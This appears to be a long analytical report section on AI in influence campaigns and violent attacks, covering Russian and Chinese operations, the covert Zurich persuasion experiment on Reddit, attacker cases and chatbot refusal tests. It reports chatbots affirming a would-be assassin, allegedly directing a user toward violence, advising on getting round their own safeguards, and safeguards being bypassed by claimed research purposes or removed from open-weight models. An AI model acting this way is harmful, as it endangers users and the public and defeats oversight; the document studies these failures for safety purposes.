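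1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and 10% for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump. In the last month, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian posts appeared because an ordinary account had shared them.

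Users rated their positions on eight issues, such as a border wall with Mexico, from 0 to 100. Those with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move measurably closer to Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated change in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78).

Eady and colleagues conclude that the campaign on Twitter probably had no more than a minor influence on individuals. That is a fair reading, but the study cannot rule out an effect large enough to change the result in a close state. They compare their estimate with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, but he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points. Hillary Clinton would have needed several such states to win the election.

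The concentration of exposure also weakens the test, because 1% of this sample is only about 15 people. For nearly all the attitude measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, that limit would be 6 points, about as much as one AI-written argument moved opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The estimates were much closer to zero.

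The study covers one platform and did not randomise who saw the posts. It also cannot measure the reaction to the campaign's discovery. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which led some to doubt the legitimacy of the election result. Schroeder and colleagues similarly warn that some operators may welcome exposure, in which case exaggerating a campaign's influence would help the people who ran it.

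### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

The Russian-linked website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators accidentally left parts of their instructions in some articles, which allowed Wack, Ehrett and colleagues to date the change (*Generative propaganda*, 2025).

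The researchers compared articles from before and after the switch to AI. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as the baseline. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The operators also used AI to score possible source stories, apparently to help choose which ones to rewrite.

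To compare the articles' quality before and after the switch to AI, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published in each period. Both sets raised agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Other things at the outlet may have changed at the same time, so AI may not explain all of the increase in output.

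The survey measured how articles affect people whom researchers pay to read them, so it can't show how many Americans read the site or changed their minds. The site's biggest success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated on social media. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. So AI may have helped by making a few invented stories more believable, and counting articles would not measure that effect.

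### Campaigns that AI companies have caught

AI companies can read what propagandists ask their chatbots to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, though that total includes fraud, hacking and other misuse. OpenAI rates a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A campaign scores 1 if it stayed on one platform, 3 if it reached several communities on several platforms, and 4 if mainstream media picked it up.

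The table covers campaigns reported in three OpenAI publications from 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, and the August account of the fake institute in Israel.

| Campaign | Use of ChatGPT | Reach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | News articles and supportive comments | A few hundred followers per Facebook page; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
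| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Articles, many under the name of an apparently invented academic | At most about 3,000 followers per page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts linked to the Russian network Rybar | Batches of comments for X and Telegram | Large existing audiences | High 3 |
| Fake Russian-run institute | Promotional posts and replies | Few views per post | Low 3 |
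| Chinese criticism of American tariffs and technology policy | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |

The two campaigns with the highest scores had tiny audiences on social media. They scored high because real news outlets published their articles, and an article in a news outlet has credibility that a post from a new account lacks.

The Rybar case is close to a natural experiment on why some posts get more views than others. An operator generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Since the same model wrote both posts from the same prompt, the difference in views probably came from the accounts.

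The most extensive evidence of organisation comes from one ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, and it refused. Weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching videos on YouTube, none with more than four views.

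The user's other reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of accounts, and Chinese open-weight models running on local computers. In one update, a unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

The campaigns against individuals may have done more harm. Operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and the reports described thousands of complaints meant to get another critic's account restricted. OpenAI found that X had restricted that account. According to the user, some dissidents posted less or gave up. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but a campaign succeeds if it silences a critic, even if nobody else reads its posts.

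Anthropic's cases come closer to Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm. In 2025 the company found a commercial service that ran 100 personas on Facebook and X for political clients. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and were meant to last rather than go viral. The service also used Claude to decide when each persona should comment, like or share, according to Candid.Technology. So these accounts had lasting identities and some automated coordination, but the swarms Schroeder and colleagues fear would have thousands of them.

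Anthropic's September 2026 publication includes nine influence campaigns, with origins ranging from Russia and Iran to Africa and Europe. The news station WDBO reports that some groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people and pushed the same political view over a week. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they are not typical of misuse in general.

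### The GoLaxy documents

Company records cover only customers who were caught. A leak from GoLaxy, a Chinese contractor that grew out of a state research institute, gives a view from inside the industry. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes the 399 leaked pages, which Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found and *The New York Times* reported on in August 2025.

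GoLaxy's main product, GoPro, collects posts, builds profiles of individuals and produces messages tailored to them. The documents say it takes in 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat alone, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. GoLaxy also wrote that the system could already follow political situations, choose targets in real time and create high-quality content.

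In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson concluded that AI propaganda was operational and already changing how people can manipulate public opinion. Vanderbilt University made a more careful claim in *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), which states that the firm GoLaxy "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Defense One (2025) adds that GoLaxy seems to follow Beijing's security priorities, but that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

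The leak is good evidence of what the firm wanted to build and who its customers might be, but poor evidence that the product worked, because a contractor has every reason to praise its own product. Measuring effectiveness was identified as a fundamental challenge in a Lawfare discussion with the researchers. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, mentions a claim by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform, without vouching for the figure. Even an accurate count would not measure the accounts' influence, because accounts that nobody follows may influence nobody.

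### The unauthorised experiment on Reddit

One field test did record whether people changed their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Users award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

Some of the AI accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments, and that no user had raised the possibility that AI was involved. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only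 when the researchers told them.

The moderators made it public in April 2025. Users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The result is the strongest sign that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey who don't know an AI is involved. But members of this forum come to hear opposing arguments, and its rules encourage them to say when one changes their mind. They can also award a delta for a small change of view on a minor point. The comparison with human comments was not randomised. The experiment tested covert persuasion but not synthetic consensus, because the accounts were not used to fake agreement with one another. Few universities are likely to approve another study like it.

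### Why the field records show so little influence

AI has large effects in experiments and simulations, but most field records show growing output and little measured influence. Much of the gap exists because the campaigns were weak. A video with four views could not have persuaded many people, however well its influence was measured. Many operators also seem to care more about satisfying their managers than persuading an audience. In the Argentinian campaign, staff had instructions to post 20 times a day from each account and report daily, and OpenAI judged that the activity was meant to look like engagement rather than achieve it.

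Most of these campaigns also use AI less persuasively than the experiments do. They post short comments, whereas the largest laboratory effects come from conversations lasting several minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that covert operations now hold two-way conversations with members of the public, but nobody has published a measurement of their effects. Operators could fix both weaknesses by buying accounts with large followings and letting a model reply to people at length, so the past failures are only a modest reason to expect later campaigns to fail.

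Weak measurement matters more for campaigns that did reach people, such as DC Weekly and Rybar. View counts do not measure whether viewers believed what they saw, and small effects are hard to detect. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 40,000 people in each to reliably detect a one-percentage-point change in an evenly split vote. The study by Eady and colleagues had 1,496 people in total. AI companies have no control group and see only what operators do with the companies' own models.

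Successful concealment is the hardest explanation to test. Published cases include only the campaigns that someone discovered, and careless operators are easier to discover. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with OpenAI or Anthropic. The Zurich accounts went unnoticed for months on a forum with active moderators. However, the failure to find a successful swarm is not evidence that one exists, and larger campaigns are harder to keep secret. A campaign can hide who runs its accounts, but to change a whole country's opinion it must show its message to millions of people, any of whom might ask where it came from. A campaign aimed at a few hundred members of one forum would face much less scrutiny.

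## Cases of attackers who used chatbots

Attackers often leave better records than influence campaigns do, because police can seize a phone and read what its owner asked a chatbot. Several organisations now collect such cases, but their totals differ widely. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, lists 12 incidents, 11 of them since the start of 2025. Six were completed attacks, which killed 12 people. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from a London non-profit, counts more than 30 cases linked to more than 70 deaths.

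### Why the totals differ

Tech Against Terrorism includes any public case of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The Centre covers fewer regions and leaves out India, where a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people in November 2025. The National reports that an engineer in the group behind the bombing had used ChatGPT and YouTube for technical research. The bombing killed about as many people as the six attacks on the Centre's list combined.

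Counting cases more loosely gives a still larger total. The Middle East Media Research Institute, an American monitoring group, includes in its count the man who killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). He had AI-enabled glasses, which he probably used mainly as a camera.

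These totals include everyone killed by attackers who used a chatbot, even if a search engine would have answered the same questions, so they don't measure how many deaths AI caused. Suppose chatbots made each attack 10% deadlier. Without them, there would have been about 64 deaths instead of 70 (70 ÷ 1.1), so AI would account for about six. If every attacker would have given up without a chatbot, AI would account for all 70. The lists don't contain the evidence needed to choose between these figures.

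The rise since 2025 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) also describes a sharp increase, but ordinary people were using chatbots more as well. Brian Fishman, who works on strategic risks at OpenAI, told the British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because it is by far the most widely used chatbot (HeadTopics, *Southport Inquiry*). Police and journalists are probably also more likely to look for chatbot use than they were in 2023. But court cases lag behind events by months or years, so some recent plots will not be on any list yet.

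### Planning, writing and motive

The best-known cases differ in what the chatbot reportedly did.

| Case | Harm | Reported role of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025: car explosion outside a Trump hotel | Only the attacker died | Planning |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025: stabbings at a school | Three girls wounded | Planning and a manifesto |
| Delhi, November 2025: car bomb | At least 12 killed | Technical research |
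| Windsor Castle, December 2021: attempt to kill the Queen | None | Encouragement |
| Miami, September 2025: alleged armed "mission" | None at the scene; the user later killed himself | Allegedly supplied the motive |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026: shootings at a home and a school | Eight killed, and the attacker | Disputed |

Most of these cases involve planning, partly because Tech Against Terrorism's definition selects for it. They are relevant to how people move from commitment to action, since someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack has usually decided, or half decided, to carry it out. They are weak evidence that chatbots persuade anyone to become violent.

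Organised groups have made more use of AI for propaganda. The Middle East Media Research Institute found supporters of Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other groups experimenting with AI to make posters, music videos and audio versions of existing texts. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) concluded that groups had been fairly slow to adopt AI and had mostly used it to improve things they already did.

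### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Police arrested him before he reached her. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged thousands of messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered "That's very wise" and added that he was well trained, according to the technology news site DIGIT. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years for treason.

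Chail did not get the idea from Sarai. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, and prosecutors said he had earlier applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police to get closer to the royal family. He was also psychotic by the time of the attempt. But Sarai responded to his plan with approval, whereas a friend might have argued with him or called someone. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of British terrorism law, warns that chatbots can create a "closed loop" of radicalisation, partly because of their sycophancy. Chail's case fits that description, though we can't know whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai.

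For several years it was almost the only case. In July 2025, Nair, a journalist at LADbible, reported Hall as saying that the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI could suggest that "the whole issue is overblown". At that time, most of the cases on current lists were very recent or had not yet happened.

### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself in October 2025 after about two months of increasingly intense conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini presented itself as his conscious wife and drew him into a fantasy about rescuing it from people watching them both. It also alleges that Gemini sent him, armed with knives, to a place near Miami's airport to intercept a truck and leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he went home.

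Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. It said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but acknowledged that its models are not perfect.

If the allegations are accurate, this is the strongest known case of a chatbot supplying a motive. Chail brought his own grievance and target to the conversation, whereas Gavalas, according to the lawsuit, got both from Gemini. However, the complaint contains only one side's selection from a very long record, and a few alarming messages can read differently among thousands of others. Google's account and the lawsuit's could also both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and return to the fantasy a few messages later. Only the full conversations could show how often Gemini did each.

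### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Police believe she shot her mother and a sibling at home before going to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant.

In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's automated system flagged conversations in which the shooter described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company closed her account but did not call the police.

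*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (CityNews, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation for not referring the shooter to the police. The company said it referred users only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that her activity did not seem to meet this standard. It added that too many referrals would invade people's privacy and cause distress, for example when officers arrive at someone's home unannounced. Fishman repeated to the Southport Inquiry that staff had not identified credible and imminent planning, and said the process had improved since. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals about such planning in the third quarter of 2026.

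It isn't clear that a report from OpenAI would have prevented the shootings. Police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and the gaming platform Roblox had banned her for activity connected with a simulated shooting spree. Nobody seems to have put these signs together. A report might have prompted someone to do so, or it might only have led to another police visit.

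It is even harder to judge whether ChatGPT affected her motive. CityNews also describes posts about psychotic breaks, childhood trauma and an interest in mass shooters. On a gore site, a user believed to be Van Rootselaar commented that she found violent content addictive. With so many influences, it may be impossible to isolate the effect of one. In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* published some of the conversations, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its own safeguards. That is evidence that the safeguards failed seriously, but it does not establish that ChatGPT made her want to kill.

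More evidence about the Tumbler Ridge shooting should follow. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that several victims and families are suing OpenAI, and that a California judge has ordered the shooter's conversations made public. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its replies could have influenced behaviour. OpenAI is challenging an order to hand over documents for that investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

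### How often chatbots refuse to help

Researchers cannot rerun an attack without the chatbot, but they can test which chatbots answer an attacker's questions. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes the first such test by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The questions covered 26 kinds of terrorist misuse and stated a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose. Testers asked each question only once, even if the model refused. An answer counted as useful if it provided more than an automated web search could collect in a similar time.

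About a third of the answers met that standard. Models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content. When testers said they were doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content of the request was the same. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The one-third figure is an average across 27 models, most of which are not the ones most people use. The big consumer chatbots did better. On a safety index out of 100, Anthropic's Claude scored 98, Gemini 90, ChatGPT 86 and Grok 83, according to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*. The comparison favoured Claude, because the researchers tested a more advanced paid version of Claude but the lightest consumer setting of the others.

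ChatGPT scored 86 even though it refused outright only 48% of the time, because the index also takes account of how serious the help was. A model can therefore score well if its answers contain little that is dangerous. Fishman told the inquiry that OpenAI relies on "safe completions", answers that stay helpful while leaving out the harmful part. Refusal rates alone are therefore a poor measure of safety, as Tech Against Terrorism says.

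The second edition, in October 2026, tested 162 models on 627 questions. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that only two of the 134 ranked models passed, both from Anthropic. Forty-one gave at least four answers that a terrorist could have used without further information, and 24 of those models fully answered a user who said he was a terrorist and meant to cause mass harm. Open-weight models without their safeguards did worst. A self-described Nazi had given one of these models a persona and was selling access to it for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi slogans.

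The Nazi chatbot matters more for motive than the other results do. Two open-weight models had refused to explain how to radicalise someone gradually, but altered copies of both gave step-by-step answers. A teenager who pays for a Nazi chatbot presumably already has some sympathy for its views, but in the petition experiments, chatbots most easily moved sympathisers to act.

In December 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group working with the broadcaster CNN, posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots about violent attacks. The chatbots helped in about three-quarters of cases and discouraged violence in 12%, according to tportal's *'Sretno i sigurno pucanje!'*, a Croatian news report. ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity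 helped in 100% of cases and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its replies. Character.AI, a companion service, encouraged violence seven times.

OpenAI called the methods flawed and misleading, though it had strengthened its safeguards since the test. Google said the researchers had used an older model that no longer runs Gemini. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Character.AI pointed to its prominent disclaimers, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. The later tests, on newer models, found the same wide differences between developers, although Google's objection is fair in that any such test covers only the models available at the time.

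Both organisations mainly tested help with attacks. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models would try to talk someone into extreme positions, including support for radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even though the researchers used no tricks to get round its safeguards. The study measured only whether the models tried to persuade, because no people took part in the conversations.

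### Does AI change what terrorists can do?

Hadley wrote his article in *CTC Sentinel*, a counter-terrorism journal published at the American military academy at West Point, in reply to the sceptical case the journal had published in May 2026. The sceptics accept that terrorists use AI and will use it more, but argue that it speeds up existing tasks such as research and translation without giving terrorists a new kind of capability.

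Their argument rests largely on history. Terrorists tend to choose weapons that are cheap, simple and reliable. Al-Qaeda spent years on chemical and biological weapons and never developed a serious capability. Despite years of official warnings, no one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, adds that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Experimenting with new methods also exposes a group to detection.

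The sceptics argue that radicalisation is still a social process that nobody has shown how to automate. More propaganda will not help recruiters much if people have no attention to spare for it, and religious extremists may distrust a message from a machine.

The individual cases mostly support the sceptics. The attackers used knives, guns and vehicles, and there is no public evidence that a chatbot gave any of them a method that did not exist before. Hadley agrees with most of the sceptics' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because an open-weight model with its safeguards removed is itself cheap and simple to use, and no company can see what its user types. He also thinks the sceptics look for a single decisive piece of information, when many small bits of help and encouragement may add up over a long conversation. That is plausible, particularly given the Chail case, but tests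 that ask a single question cannot measure this cumulative effect.

The evidence from Nigeria is harder for sceptics to explain. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two factions of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. According to HSToday's summary of her findings, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both factions had set up specialist AI units, which put commanders' questions to chatbots and passed the answers back. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. Foreign jihadists had come to train selected commanders, and about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

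Former members described using chatbots before, during and after attacks, for help with weapons as well as tactics. They said the chatbots sometimes refused, but that trained users could get around the refusals. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and had later learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

This contradicts the view that terrorist groups adopt AI slowly and use it mainly for propaganda. Religion did not deter these fighters from using AI either. One former commander said, "God has helped us, and so will AI", although asking a machine for tactical advice is different from accepting its authority on doctrine.

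The study is closer to the sceptics' view on what AI achieved for the groups. Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved their capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Her evidence is former fighters' recollections, and they may have credited AI with improvements that came from the foreign trainers or from experience. Smaller, better-coordinated raids are only a gain in efficiency, but that gain is more worrying for a Nigerian armed group with thousands of fighters, which can use it to kill a great many people, than for a lone attacker in Finland.

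Sources also disagree about when she did the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mostly to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. If the earlier dates are right, the fighters were describing much weaker models than their former comrades can use now. The study did not test whether the fighters' methods would work against current safeguards.

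Some of the former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, though the factions had so far used AI only in conventional ways. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to such weapons. A group also needs materials and organisation, and if it depends on local people for recruits and supplies, it risks losing their support by killing indiscriminately. Someone acting alone has no such support to lose, but usually has far less money and no one to help.

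## From measured effects to catastrophe: the arguments and the arithmetic

AI persuasion could lead to catastrophe through a lone attacker with a mass-casualty weapon, communal violence, the capture of a state by a leader or faction, or a public too divided or misled to respond to a crisis. Each route depends on different steps between exposure and mass harm, so evidence that one route is unlikely may not make the others less likely.

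| Route | What has to happen | What is hardest to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty attack | Someone comes to accept killing strangers and gets a weapon that can kill thousands | Whether AI can supply both the will and the weapon |
| Communal violence | A false or inflamed report reaches people who already fear a group, enough of them gather, and nobody stops them | Whether AI makes outbreaks larger or more frequent |
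| Capture of a state | A leader or faction out-persuades its rivals, and officials and soldiers go along with it | Whether better persuasion can decide the struggle |
| Failed response to a crisis | People distrust good advice, or one another, when a pandemic or war comes | How much worse the response becomes |

### What each route needs

A mass-casualty attack needs very few people and almost no coordination. Roughly,

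expected attacks = people willing to kill on that scale × chance that each gets a working weapon

AI could raise both numbers, and doubling each would quadruple the expected number of attacks. The evidence on whether AI helps people make weapons is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Early studies found that AI gave people little or no benefit over using only the internet, while a later one found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks. But an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes trained people faster. If it mainly helps trained people, persuading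 one microbiologist to carry out an attack would be more dangerous than persuading a thousand untrained people.

Communal violence can start from a false report, as it did after the Southport murders, but people have never needed AI to spread one. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) points out that a plain lie or a photograph taken out of context is usually enough to mislead people, and that the source of a story matters more than its technical quality. A poor video shared by the BBC will convince more people than a sharp one from a stranger. AI may help more by running dozens of accounts that describe the same attack and look like independent witnesses. Even then, the historical cases suggest that the killing reaches a catastrophic scale only if soldiers or police join in or stand aside.

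To capture a state, a faction has to win over or get round the people who could stop it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, list persuasion alongside weapons development, strategic planning and hacking as abilities a few senior officials might keep for themselves once AI surpasses human experts. They also worry that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A ruler with machines that always obeyed would have fewer people to persuade, so persuasion may be a fairly small part of this route. It could matter more in the early stages, when a leader still needs public consent to weaken the courts or postpone an election.

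A failed response to a crisis could kill many people without anyone becoming violent. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) focuses mainly on the risk that better propaganda will make societies worse at noticing and solving problems of every kind. As an illustration, if a pandemic would kill a million people in a well-informed country, and misplaced distrust of doctors raised the toll by 5%, another 50,000 people would die, even though a survey might find only a small average fall in trust. This is the only route by which slight changes in the opinions of millions of people could directly do great harm. AI's role would be very hard to prove afterwards, because the distrust would have many other causes.

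### A worked calculation

Suppose that a country has 50 million adults and that 1% of them, or 500,000 people, have a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that urges them to act for a cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested such conversations, the first experiment raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. At that rate,

500,000 × 0.128 = 64,000

more people would take a cheap action such as signing. The number who become violent then depends on a rate that no experiment has measured.

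| Share of the 64,000 who go on to violence | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64 |
| 1 in 100 | 640 |

The top and bottom rows differ a hundredfold, and the precise figure of 12.8 doesn't narrow that gap. McCauley and Moskalenko roughly estimate that 1% of people with radical ideas act on them. If 1% of the 64,000 became violent, people who had signed a petition for better treatment of pigs would be about as likely to act violently as people who think suicide bombing is justified. An estimate of 640 violent people is therefore far too high for an ordinary cause.

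A rate of 1% is more plausible if the campaign reaches only people who already approve of violence, but there are far fewer of them. With 50,000 such people, the same steps give 6,400 extra low-effort actions and 64 violent people. Even 64 may be too high, because it includes people who would have attacked someone without the conversation.

None of these totals amounts to a catastrophe unless the attackers have exceptional weapons or bring in many others.

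### How coordination changes the result

The multiplication treats each person as deciding alone. In collective violence, people's decisions depend on what others do, and in threshold models one more participant may lead a hundred others to join, or none.

A simple formula gives a sense of the difference this makes. If each violent person draws in R others on average, and each of those draws in R more, then

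total = starters ÷ (1 − R), as long as R is below 1

Six starters lead to a total of 12 violent people when R is 0.5, and to 60 when R is 0.9. If R reaches 1, the expected total keeps growing until the movement runs out of recruits or someone stops it. A campaign that raised R from 0.5 to 0.9 would multiply the number of violent people by five without adding any starters.

R depends heavily on circumstances. Quick arrests lower it, and a government that arms its supporters raises it. The disputed estimate that radio accounted for a tenth of participation in the Rwandan genocide includes men whom militias recruited in neighbouring villages, so it counts some of the spread from person to person. A survey of chatbot users who never meet one another would not measure any of that spread.

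The multiplication can also overstate the harm when people need to coordinate to cause it. Six people scattered among 50 million adults may never find each other, and if they look for allies on an open forum, one of the people who reply may be a police officer. The harm could depend less on how many people a chatbot persuades than on whether something puts them in touch.

### What it costs to get people talking

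The calculation also assumes that 500,000 people will talk to the chatbot at all. Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to arrange this. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements that invited Americans to chat, and 55 people typed at least one message. Including about 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. In the team's survey experiment, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points when measured five weeks later, so

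$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74 per persuaded voter

Paying each person $1 to take part lowered the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated that persuading a voter with ordinary video advertisements costs $100. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the range for chatbots in the published study as $48 to $75.

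Chatbots look cheaper than videos partly because Chen and colleagues reduced only the videos' effect to allow for people paying less attention in real life than in a survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of that effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the $100 figure uses the lowest answer, 1%, which the researchers preferred because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate them. At 14%, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7. The study is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are the cheaper method, although later models have been more persuasive than the ones it used.

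It is better evidence that attention is scarce. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) typed two or more messages. If all 50 million adults in the worked example saw the same advertisement and responded at that rate, there would be about 440,000 conversations, fewer than the 500,000 assumed, and some of them would end after two messages. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, whereas a month of YouTube advertising can reach about 42 million people. Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional campaigning is much easier to scale up.

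Scarce attention hinders outsiders most, such as a foreign government or a small extremist group. A company with a popular chatbot already has people's attention, and so does a government that can tell the company what the chatbot should say. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The scarcity of attention is therefore a better reason to doubt that a foreign campaign will succeed than to doubt that a government could use AI to entrench itself.

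### The case for alarm

Kokotajlo wrote his post two years before ChatGPT appeared and labelled it speculation. He argued that AI could be very persuasive without matching people at everything, so powerful persuasion tools could arrive before more general systems. They could also learn from millions of conversations, which no human propagandist can do. He expected gradual progress and better defences, and thought it unlikely that AI propaganda would drive the world insane.

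The argument for worrying anyway is that small advantages compound. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a tool that makes a group's ideas spread 10% better. If people pass an idea on 25 times in succession and the advantage applies each time, the idea reaches about 11 times as many people as it would without the tool (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). That holds only while there are new people to reach and no rival has the same tool. Kokotajlo expected the best-equipped ideologies to crowd out the others and become harder to leave, which could contribute to terrorism, revolution or world war.

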